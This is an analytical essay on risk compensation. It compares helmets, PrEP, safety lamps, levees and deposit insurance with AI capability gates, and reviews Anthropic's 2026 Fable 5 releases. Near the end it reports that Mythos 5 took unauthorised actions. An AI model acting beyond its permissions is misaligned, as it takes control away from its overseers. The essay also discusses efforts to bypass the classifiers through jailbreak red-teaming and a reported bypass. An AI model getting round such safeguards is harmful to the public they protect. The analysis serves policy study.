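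People in helmets pressed the button an average of 40 times on balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31 times for people in caps. They also reported more appetite for thrills and new experiences on a questionnaire, scoring 23 out of 40 against 19. The helmets offered no protection in the balloon task, so Gamble and Walker suggested that wearing one had brought safety to mind and made people bolder in general. The University of Bath's *helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking* reported their suggestion that the finding might apply even to decisions on the battlefield.

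For capability gates, this response would be more worrying than those seen on the roads, because a gate on one field could make users bolder in all the others.

But the experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim. Radun and Lajunen point out that the experimenters knew its purpose and spent time fitting each person's headgear, so they could have conveyed what they expected. Gamble and Walker also didn't report how they recruited participants. If these were students who knew of the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research, some may have guessed what the helmet was for.

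The questionnaire result is a reason for doubt. The questionnaire measures a personality trait, which wearing a helmet for a few minutes should hardly change, yet the groups differed more on it than on the balloon task. Participants answered it only after putting on the headgear, so there is no earlier score to show whether the groups already differed. The helmet group may have included more thrill-seekers by chance, which could also explain the balloon result.

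Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the finding with 40 people and a different game. On each turn, players chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout. The helmet group did not take more risks overall or score higher on the thrill-seeking questionnaire. But when the alternative was the safest gamble, which paid 5 or 6 cents, the helmet group chose the risky one 49 per cent of the time and the control group 26 per cent.

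Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as indifference to risk. They also found weaker brain activity of a kind linked to self-control, but that activity did not predict how often a person chose the risky gamble. The helmet group wore a shower cap and a helmet over the electrodes, while the control group wore only the electrodes. People who are hot and uncomfortable may pay less attention to a long series of choices about a few cents. The idea that protection in one area makes people bolder everywhere is therefore still a hypothesis.

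### Whether helmets reduce injuries

Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and two, both Walker's, supported it. Two of the reviewers, Olivier and Radun, had a stake in the dispute because they had published criticism of Walker's work.

The count is less decisive than it looks because most of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who didn't, and careful people may be more likely to wear one. One of the 18 found that young people without helmets were more likely to smoke, skip school and bully others, which doesn't show whether wearing a helmet changes how someone cycles.

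Only three studies, all in Norway, observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Regular wearers rode more slowly without their helmets, but people who weren't used to helmets did not speed up when they put one on. The reviewers count this as evidence against risk compensation. It suggests that a new helmet law would not immediately make cyclists who don't wear helmets reckless. But regular wearers may have slowed down because they had become used to riding faster with a helmet's protection, and a short experiment on new wearers would miss any change that takes months.

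A helmet law provides a better test because it changes the behaviour of people who would not have chosen to wear a helmet. In New South Wales, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25 to 77 per cent after the state made helmets compulsory. A technical report found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often than before the law.

Weak studies can be influential in a field with so few experiments. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that reached a false conclusion, which other researchers then cited as evidence that men in helmets take more risks.

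The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reviews the main meta-analyses. In the two largest, which pooled 40 and 55 studies, cyclists with helmets had 69 and 60 per cent lower odds of a serious head injury, respectively.

These figures compare people who have crashed, so they cannot show whether helmets lead to more crashes. But if we treat the odds as a rough guide to risk, helmeted cyclists would have to crash two and a half to three times as often to cancel the benefit. None of the behavioural studies suggests an increase close to that size. Büth and colleagues also cite a study that found a 46 per cent fall in fatal crashes after Australia's helmet law. That count would include deaths from any additional crashes, but it could also have fallen because the law put people off cycling.

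If a helmet law led fewer people to cycle, it would reduce exposure to crashes, whereas the fear about capability gates is that they would increase exposure to AI risks. The people who stopped cycling would also lose the exercise. *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries*, a study from a Norwegian trauma centre, cites evidence that any decline in cycling after a helmet law shrinks over time. *Recommend or mandate?*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies, found that among cyclists who crashed, helmet laws reduced head injuries by 20 per cent and serious head injuries by 55 per cent.

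Helmets protect only the head. The larger meta-analyses found no clear effect on neck injuries, and helmets don't protect wrists. If helmets led people to crash 20 per cent more often, serious head injuries would still fall by more than half, but broken wrists would rise by about 20 per cent. Nobody has shown that this happens with helmets, but something like it may have happened with PrEP.

### What changed when people took PrEP

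Condoms protect against HIV and many other sexually transmitted infections, while the drug PrEP protects only against HIV. Someone who takes PrEP and stops using condoms may therefore be much safer from HIV but more exposed to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chlamydia.

A blinded trial, in which nobody knows who has the real pill, is good for testing whether the drug works but poor at detecting risk compensation. Anyone might be taking a placebo, so both groups have the same reason to be careful. Rojas Castro and colleagues explain that a proper test would compare people who believe they are protected with people who believe they are not, and that creating those beliefs would be unethical. Researchers therefore also rely on open-label studies, in which participants know they are taking the drug.

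Rojas Castro and colleagues describe two reviews of this evidence. One found that PrEP prevented HIV in every population studied, with no sign that people used condoms less or had more partners, even in open-label studies that followed the trials. The review cautioned that these participants had received counselling and had already been through a trial, so other users might behave differently.

The other review covered open-label studies and demonstration projects, and found some evidence that people used condoms less and had condomless sex with more partners. The change may have been limited to men who already had sex without condoms. The studies measured condom use so differently that the reviewers could combine only the figures on diagnosed infections.

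In interviews with 41 participants in PROUD, a PrEP study, about half said that they took more risks on the drug, but all of them had sometimes gone without condoms before. In interviews from another study, iPrEx, people who had planned to use PrEP so that they could stop using condoms had not stopped. The biggest change was that they felt safe instead of constantly worrying about HIV.

A growing number of studies report more sexually transmitted infections other than HIV among PrEP users. PrEP cannot be responsible for all of this, since infection rates were already rising worldwide before the drug was available. PrEP users also have regular tests, often at several sites on the body, and more testing finds more infections. The infections are concentrated among relatively few people. In one analysis, a quarter of users accounted for just over three-quarters of them.

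It is therefore hard to say how much of the increase comes from changed behaviour. But the English cost study discussed earlier shows how both trends can occur together. On its assumptions, HIV infections fall by more than half even though exposure rises by 20 per cent. Gonorrhoea, which the drug does not prevent, would rise by 20 per cent if it increased in line with exposure. A study that counted only one of these infections would miss either the benefit or the harm.

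The harms that a safeguard doesn't target do not have to rise. One modelling study found that if enough men who have sex with men took PrEP, other sexually transmitted infections could decline substantially, because PrEP's routine tests would catch cases without symptoms. In that scenario, the testing prevents more of these infections than the change in behaviour causes.

People who don't take PrEP may also change their behavior. Holt and Murphy, whose work Rojas Castro and colleagues discuss, suggest that some may worry less about HIV because they know others are on PrEP, and so take more risks without being protected themselves. Wider use of PrEP appears so far to have lowered HIV infections in the community overall, but a study that followed only PrEP users could not have detected riskier behavior among non-users.

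### The cost of waiting

By 2015, researchers had strong evidence that PrEP worked, and the World Health Organization had recommended it. An editorial in *The Lancet HIV* asked why the world was still waiting. A published reply said that decision-makers lacked information about people's own responsibility to use condoms, how much it matters to have sex without fear of HIV, and how important preventing HIV is compared with a possible rise in other infections.

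Rojas Castro and colleagues see this as moral judgement about sex presented as caution. They list earlier measures that met the same suspicion, including the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment, needle exchanges and the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). They say there is no evidence that changes in behaviour have undermined any of the measures used against HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. When effective HIV treatment arrived in 1996, many people feared it would make patients careless. A later meta-analysis of 56 studies found that people on treatment had 27 per cent lower odds of sex without a condom than those who were not. This doesn't support the fear, though it also doesn't prove that treatment made anyone more careful, because people who stay in treatment may differ from those who don't.

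Delaying protection can cause harm even if people would respond to it by taking more risks. Under the English study's assumptions, PrEP would prevent about 57 of every 100 HIV infections that a group would have without it, even after allowing for the extra exposure. Rojas Castro and colleagues don't estimate how much of the actual delay came from fear of risk compensation rather than price or other obstacles, so the total harm from that fear is unknown.

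Rojas Castro and colleagues argue that PrEP should be judged by how well it prevents HIV. This is a good reason not to call the drug a failure when gonorrhoea rises, but patients with gonorrhoea still need treatment, and health services have to plan for it. The researchers accept this in practice. They recommend peer counselling and routine testing for HIV and other infections, and they point to early trials of doxycycline, an antibiotic that might prevent some of the bacterial infections. A health service can therefore offer PrEP promptly while monitoring the other harms, and the monitoring shows where people need further protection.

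### What carries over to a gate

A gate on virology protects against one hazard, just as PrEP protects only against HIV. If the gate leads a developer to release the model more widely, misuse for biology could fall while fraud or accidents with coding agents increase. A developer that tracks only misuse in the gated field would miss that increase, so it needs to measure the other harms before and after the release.

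The size of the response is much harder to generalize to AI developers. Cyclists and PrEP users mostly protect themselves and suffer if they misjudge the risk, although a PrEP user's partners may suffer too. If a developer misjudges a gate, most of the harm falls on strangers, and the developer has more to gain from taking the risk.

Feedback is also slower for gates. HIV infections are common enough for a trial to count, and PrEP users learn from regular tests when something has gone wrong. A catastrophic misuse of AI might happen once or never, so years without one would be weak evidence that the gate works. Unlike helmets, gates also face attackers who will search for ways around them.

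The argument about delay depends on whether people are exposed to the danger while they wait. HIV was already spreading, so people who had to wait for PrEP remained exposed to it. If a developer holds back a gated model that the public cannot otherwise use, nobody can misuse that model in the meantime, although people who would have benefited from it lose out. The lesson from PrEP applies more directly when the model, or a rival's equivalent, is already in public use without a gate. Holding back the gate for fear of how people might respond then leaves everyone exposed to a danger that the gate could reduce.

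## Weigh the evidence from mines, flood defences and banks

Unlike a cyclist, an AI developer chooses risks for other people. So do coal mine owners, councils that approve houses behind levees (embankments that hold back rivers), and banks that lend out their customers' savings. A safeguard allowed each of these three groups to do more of something dangerous, and the resulting harm depended heavily on what else restrained them.

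### The miners' safety lamp

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle can ignite it. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. As James (2015) recounts in *Safety Underground*, the disaster led local campaigners to seek help from the chemist Humphry Davy. In 1815 Davy enclosed a lamp's flame in fine wire gauze. Air and gas could pass through the mesh, but the metal absorbed so much heat that the flame could not spread to the gas outside. The engineer George Stephenson developed his own safety lamp at almost the same time.

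Until then, the main alternative to a naked flame in a gassy pit was the steel mill, a hand-turned wheel that struck sparks from flint. It gave a weak light, needed two people working in turns and could itself set off an explosion. Many gassy seams therefore stayed closed until the lamp arrived.

John Buddle, who managed collieries in the north-east, described the lamp's effect to a House of Lords committee in 1829. The transcript, *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, covers 34 years of mining, less than half of them with the lamp. Buddle thought the lamp had reduced explosions, but said the loss of life had been "nearly about the same". He attributed this to owners working mines that would have been impossible to work without the lamp, including old collieries they had reopened for their excellent coal.

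In 1835 a House of Commons committee reported a worse figure, a 20 per cent rise in deaths, from 447 in the 18 years before the safety lamp to 538 in the 18 years after (Boyd, 1879, *Coal Mines Inspection*). The committee blamed higher output, larger workings and the opening of gassier seams. It also admitted that it had failed to get accurate numbers because many counties sent none.

James gives a much more favourable account, in which deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply. This account and the committee's can both be true. If output had doubled between the committee's two periods, for example, its figures would mean 40 per cent fewer deaths per ton. There is weaker evidence that deaths per miner also fell. Hair (1968), in *Mortality from Violence in British Coal-Mines*, judged that safety probably improved in all the gassier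 coalfields but may not have improved elsewhere.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the lamp. The rise in total deaths overstates how much owners responded to the lamp if they would have dug more coal anyway, and deaths were already climbing fast before 1815. Deaths per ton overstate the lamp's benefit if the lamp was the reason owners dug the extra coal. The evidence therefore supports a large offset, but not a precise estimate of its size.

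Buddle also had a reason to blame the seams. Galloway (1882) reports in *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* that 840 people died in pits Buddle supervised, and thinks poor ventilation had much to do with the deaths. In 1835 Buddle was sending 5,000 cubic feet of air a minute through Wallsend colliery, while the managers of Hetton colliery were using 96,300. That year an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys in a seam that miners could work only with the lamp. In 1852 another parliamentary committee concluded that people had neglected ventilation in mines because they relied too much on the lamp.

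The lamp seems to have led owners to send miners into more dangerous places, and some managers to neglect another safeguard that those places needed even more.

People also overrated the lamp. A strong draught or a single broken wire could make it unsafe. When the 1835 committee had the known lamps tested in a laboratory, gas exploded inside all but one design. Davy had warned some of his friends about the lamp's limits, and the committee regretted that he had not made those warnings more public.

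The owners gained most, along with people who bought the coal. In 1817 a group of owners gave Davy silver plate worth £2,500. They had money at stake, since sinking a pit could cost more than £30,000 and Buddle said that nobody would insure one, but the miners risked their lives. When an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 men and boys in 1844, the jury called it an accident, which freed the owners from compensating the families.

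Parliament was slow to respond. It created a mines inspectorate in 1850, with four inspectors at first, and made adequate ventilation a general duty only in the following decade, some 40 years after the lamp. By then the best collieries were far ahead of the law. Hetton was moving 190,000 cubic feet of air a minute by 1850 and, with its neighbouring pits, 450,000 about ten years later.

Murray and Silvestre (2015) argue in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that better lamps and ventilation did as much as regulation to reduce deaths. The risk of a fatal accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent in every major European coal country except Prussia. Ventilation therefore probably limited the harm, but the ventilation law was only partly responsible.

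Even this success did not always reduce total deaths. In France, 169 miners died in accidents in 1885, and almost the same number died in a year at the turn of the century, when two-thirds more miners were at work. Each miner's risk had fallen by about 40 per cent, but growth in the workforce cancelled the reduction. Greater safety did not cause all of that growth, because France would have wanted more coal however safe the mines were, so these figures don't show a 100 per cent offset.

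### Building behind levees

A levee stops ordinary floods but not one that rises above it or breaks through. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that Americans relied too heavily on levees and similar works. People saw that the river no longer reached the land, built on it, and lost more when a big flood came. Researchers now call this extra building the levee effect. White wanted governments to consider other measures as well, including limits on building.

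If 100 houses stand on land that floods once every ten years on average, and each flood destroys all of them, the average loss is 10 houses a year. A levee that cuts the chance of a flood to 1 per cent a year reduces the average loss to one house a year. If the town then grows to 1,000 houses, the average loss returns to 10 a year, but each flood now destroys 1,000 houses instead of 100. There is also a 74 per cent chance that no flood will get through in the first 30 years, and in that time residents may come to believe the land is safe.

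Researchers disagree about how well established the effect is. *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management* (Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues, 2019) calls it well documented. But *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) says that earlier work had mostly speculated about it, and sets out to measure it across the United States.

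Researchers combined records of thousands of levees with about 70 years of annual land-use data. They aligned the records by each levee's year of construction to average urban growth before and after, and compared the protected flood plain with the surrounding county. After construction, growth sped up more on the protected land than in the county as a whole. The effect was stronger in the central and western states.

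Results varied widely around the average, and in some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built. The levee effect also seems to have reversed over time, which Ding and colleagues tentatively attribute to regulation. Comparing a flood plain with its county accounts for a regional boom, but not for the possibility that officials built levees where they already expected growth. The study also measures urban land rather than flood damage, so it shows that exposure grew faster but not whether total harm rose.

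Builders sometimes avoid land that floods. Udel, writing for University of Miami News, describes a study in which 21 per cent of Florida's new housing went up on flood plains, compared with the 40 per cent expected if builders had spread new homes evenly over the state's land. Across the country, 74 per cent of communities had limited new development on flood plains. The study covers flood plains in general, not just those behind levees, and some of that land is probably too wet to build on. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that development always fills the space available.

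Limits on building in a flood plain can push development to land just outside it. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024) finds that by 2019, 24 per cent of developed land lay immediately beside the regulated flood plain. It projects that about 22 per cent of new development between 2020 and 2060 will be within 250 metres of the boundary. Much of this land would attract builders even without the limits, because people like to live near water. But a house just outside the boundary may be almost as exposed to flooding as one just inside.

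American flood rules also loosen restrictions on building just when a levee makes building more attractive. Since 1968 the federal government has offered flood insurance in communities that agree to regulate building on flood-prone land. The strictest rules apply where the chance of a flood is at least 1 per cent a year, but they normally do not apply behind a levee that meets the federal standard for holding back a flood of that size.

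Some of the harm from levees has nothing to do with how people respond to them. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports on a study of the Mississippi River system in which levees raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them, but still prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district studied. *Flood teleconnections from levees undermine disaster resilience* warns that levees can also change water levels far away and increase the danger to towns with no protection. Counting these losses as part of the levee effect would overstate how much extra risk people took because of the levees.

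Landowners and builders get most of the gain from development behind a levee, and local governments collect more tax. Later residents bear much of the risk, often without knowing how high a flood the levee can stop, and taxpayers pay for disaster relief. The development happens over decades, so the officials who approved the houses may have retired before the levee fails.

### Insured deposits

A bank promises to return deposits on demand but lends most of the money out for years. If enough depositors fear it will fail, they all withdraw at once, which can make even a sound bank fail. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed how a guarantee can stop such runs by removing the need to withdraw before others do.

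The guarantee also removes insured depositors' reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money, because they get it back even if the bank fails. Uninsured depositors who think a bank is reckless can demand more interest or withdraw their money.

An imaginary bank has 100 to lend, of which 95 comes from depositors and 5 from its owners. It can make safe loans that will be worth 102, or risky ones that are equally likely to be worth 120 or 70. The safe loans leave the owners with 7 after depositors are repaid. The risky loans leave them with either 25 or nothing, an average of 12.5, so the owners prefer the risky loans even though those will be worth only 95 on average. If the risky loans turn out to be worth 70, the deposit insurer pays the missing 25.

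A capital requirement makes owners put up more of their own money, which can reverse that choice. If the owners have to supply 30 of the 100, the safe loans leave them with 32 and the gamble leaves them with an average of 25.

American history provides an unusually good test of whether real banks behave like this. Between 1907 and 1917, eight states set up deposit insurance for the banks they chartered. Federally chartered banks could not join, so insured and uninsured banks competed for the same customers. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) found that the insured banks took more risk and drew deposits away from their uninsured neighbours, especially while the First World War kept crop prices high. Depositors restrained risk-taking at the uninsured banks, but insurance removed that restraint at the insured ones. Farm prices collapsed after the war, many banks failed, and by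 1930 none of the eight schemes was still working.

State banks in Kansas could choose whether to join the deposit insurance system, which creates the same selection problem as drivers choosing their own safety equipment. Wheelock and Kumbhakar (1995), in *Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?*, found evidence that insurance both attracted riskier banks and encouraged risk-taking. A simple comparison of members and non-members would therefore exaggerate how much risk-taking the insurance caused.

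Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and for decades very few banks failed. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, offers an explanation that is also relevant to AI companies. In his account, bank owners could have exploited the insurance from the start by taking more risk, but restrictions on competition had made a banking licence valuable, and owners who gambled could lose it. As competition increased, licences lost value, and banks held less capital and took more risk.

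Deposit insurance became expensive in the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, which took insured deposits and mostly lent them as mortgages, had lost heavily when interest rates rose. Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 and loosened the rules on how they could use the money, while regulators let many insolvent associations stay open even though their owners had no equity left to lose. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Insurance allowed failing associations to keep raising money from depositors who had no reason to care about the risk, though it did not cause the original losses.

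Comparisons between countries also suggest that the surrounding rules matter. *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) covers 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and finds that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance, especially where institutions were weak and the government had deregulated interest rates. Some countries may have adopted insurance because their banks were already shaky, which would strengthen the correlation even if insurance did not change how banks behaved.

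*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) covers the years before and during the 2008 financial crisis. Generous deposit insurance was associated with riskier banks before the crisis and safer banks during it. Over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit, but good supervision reduced the harm in calm years. A study of either period alone would have misjudged the overall effect of insurance.

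Depositors may not have monitored their banks very well to begin with. At the end of 2022, about 94 per cent of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured, so its customers had a strong reason to monitor it. Most stayed until March 2023, when they withdrew more than $40 billion in a day after the bank announced losses. The government then protected all the deposits, including those above the insurance limit. Where depositors already monitored their bank this poorly, a formal guarantee would have reduced their monitoring by less.

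### Who gains and who bears the risk

| | Safety lamp | Levee | Deposit insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained from the extra activity | Colliery owners and coal buyers | Landowners, builders and local governments | Bank owners and their borrowers |
| Who bore the risk | Miners | Later residents and taxpayers | Insurance funds and taxpayers |
| How long the response took | Under 13 years | Decades | About ten years in the states, about 50 under federal insurance |
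| What limited it | Ventilation, later backed by law | Limits on building | Capital requirements and supervision |

An AI gate most resembles the lamp when a developer uses it to release a model it had been holding back, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Every reopened pit also exposed miners to falling roofs and floods, which the lamp did nothing to prevent, and Buddle believed that ordinary accidents did more harm in collieries than explosions did. Releasing a gated model likewise adds to the harms that its gate doesn't cover. The comparison mostly fails if an equivalent model was already in public use, because people were then exposed to those harms before the gated model was released.

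The levee is a better guide to how a gate might fail. All the customers of a gated model may depend on the same classifier, just as all the houses behind a levee depend on the same wall. If someone finds a jailbreak and publishes it, the protection can fail everywhere at once. A developer can repair a classifier much faster than a city can rebuild a levee, which limits the damage if somebody notices in time. But in both cases, people can easily mistake years without an incident for proof that the protection works.

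Deposit insurance is the closest parallel when customers or officials stop checking a model because they trust its gate. The insurer has to pay if the bank fails, so it has a reason to inspect the bank, charge it for cover and close it before the losses grow. A gate, by contrast, comes with no promise to pay if it fails, so a customer who relies on it and stops checking the model's work gives up protection without getting a guarantee in return. Strangers whom the model harms have no guarantee either.

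## Look for the response in AI releases

A developer can respond to a capability gate much faster than a town responds to a levee. The best-documented case is Anthropic's series of releases between April and November 2026, because the company explained its decisions as it made them. The evidence is therefore one-sided, since most of it comes from the company itself, which wanted to look both careful and fast.

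### From 50 partners to the public

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. On 7 April it gave the model to about 50 organisations for defensive security work, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to offer models of that class to all its users once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

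On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations and said that it had not yet built the safeguards that general access would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Partners who already had Mythos Preview could move to Claude Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's block on hacking.

Those two dates look hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be that on 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. The classifiers it launched a week later were, by its own account, strong but imprecise. They diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, along with some harmless requests about security. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". Its launch announcement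 likewise says that it tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". So Anthropic seems to have compromised on precision, which mostly inconveniences its own customers, rather than on the strength that protects everyone else.

Before Fable 5 launched, about 200 organisations had access to a Mythos-class model. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Computing capacity was the main limit on how much they could use it. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, then charge separately for the model until there was enough capacity to include it again.

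### What the tests found

The gate sends flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so it can't reduce the danger below the level that model poses. Anthropic's tests of the two underlying models give a rough idea of the difference.

| Hacking test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| Steps completed towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 49% |
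| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

If harm were proportional to success on these tests, the break-even growth in use would be a factor of 10 on the Firefox test but only about 1.1 on the last one. Harm is surely not proportional to test scores, and writing exploits is more dangerous than reproducing flaws already described. Still, the range shows how much the value of this kind of gate depends on the model behind it.

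Those reductions are relative to an ungated public release of Mythos 5. The public could already use Opus 4.8, so a release with a gate that never missed would add no hacking risk beyond the pre-launch level. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion for Fable 5. On this view, all the added risk comes from requests that the classifiers miss.

The safeguards missed very few attempts when nobody was trying to fool them. On the Chrome test they flagged 407 of 410, although on average the model had already worked for 27 turns by then. Determined attackers are harder to stop. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. More worryingly, a skilled team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one within a brief initial testing period.

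Anthropic later said its testers had spent thousands of hours in total, which is far less than the public can spend. If a model has 200 million users and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to get past the classifiers, that adds up to 20,000 hours. Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to withstand every attack, and aimed to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

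Since the classifiers diverted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, the gate did little to hold down use outside the fields it covered.

General release also brought risks that the gate was not built to stop. According to the system card, the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments, two risks that had not applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged neither risk to be significantly worse than with Opus 4.8, which was already on general release.

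It was less comfortable about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, rating the catastrophic risk as low but higher than for any previous model. It said that a well-resourced state might gain access to the unguarded abilities by stealing the model's weights. Keeping the model restricted would not have prevented a theft, so some of the extra risk came from building the model rather than from the gate or the release.

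### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In one case the researchers obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could produce the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw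 the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

The non-profit Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* defended the government's concern. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, so if people could easily bypass them, Fable 5 might be that dangerous too. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on how much a bypass unlocks. If Anthropic's tests were right, this bypass unlocked nothing unique to Mythos-class models. In June, officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was, and Anthropic and its partners began drafting one only afterwards.

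Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The gate's reported failure stopped all public use of the model for those 19 days. This response was far more cautious than the bypass seems to have justified, but the government imposed it. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", which suggests that the company would have kept Fable 5 on sale while it fixed the classifier.

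The episode may also slow later releases a little. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that a recent executive order had directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its models and their safeguards.

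### How the safeguards changed after launch

Several of Anthropic's other precautions became stricter at launch, which is evidence against the idea that a gate simply makes a developer careless. Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule even though, by its own account, this hurt it with customers. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking.

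Anthropic also widened its block on biology. In April it thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. By June it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it diverted most biology requests.

One restriction was stricter than customers would accept. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed it within days of the launch, after criticism that Anthropic was quietly downgrading certain requests. The system card's list of changes shows that requests about building frontier AI models then went to an Opus model, as the other flagged requests did.

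Anthropic had said from the start that it would narrow the blocking, and it soon did. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a classifier that diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests in the company's tests. In early September, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a stronger model whose hacking classifiers intervened about 60 per cent less often in coding sessions than Fable 5's. Eligible business customers no longer had to let Anthropic keep their data until a new system could store it on infrastructure they controlled. The 30-day rule had applied to them for about three months.

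Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean a weaker gate. If the biology classifier has become better at recognising questions about blood tests, the change helps patients without helping attackers. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous requests got through before and after it, which the 85 per cent figure doesn't measure.

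The change to hacking safeguards lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, though not to write exploits for them. In June the government had shut down a weaker model after researchers got it to identify flaws. Three months later, Anthropic advertised that ability as a feature. It seems more likely that the government overreacted in June than that Anthropic's standard slipped by September, given how many other models could find the flaws in the June report. Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because it was better at hacking, and its classifiers still blocked more than those on Claude Opus 5.

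### The November pause

In late July Anthropic reported two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could go back. These measures dealt with a model acting on its own, which a gate against misuse does not address.

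The clearest sign of a gate slowing releases came on 30 November, when Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

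Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not initially penalise the delay, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of what a delay costs.

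### Did the gate bring the release forward?

Anthropic's own statements are the best evidence that the gate sped up the launch of Fable 5. In August the company said that the alternative to its very broad biology classifier was to hold the model back until the safeguards were much better, which would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". This compares a crude gate with a more precise one, so it shows how much time Anthropic saved by accepting the crude one. It does not show when the company would have released the model if it had been unable to build any gate.

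That date might have been much later. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. Once they did, keeping its own model restricted would have protected the public less. If Anthropic would otherwise have waited until then, the gate brought the release forward by roughly six months to a year. This is only a guess, and the company may have been unwilling to wait so long.

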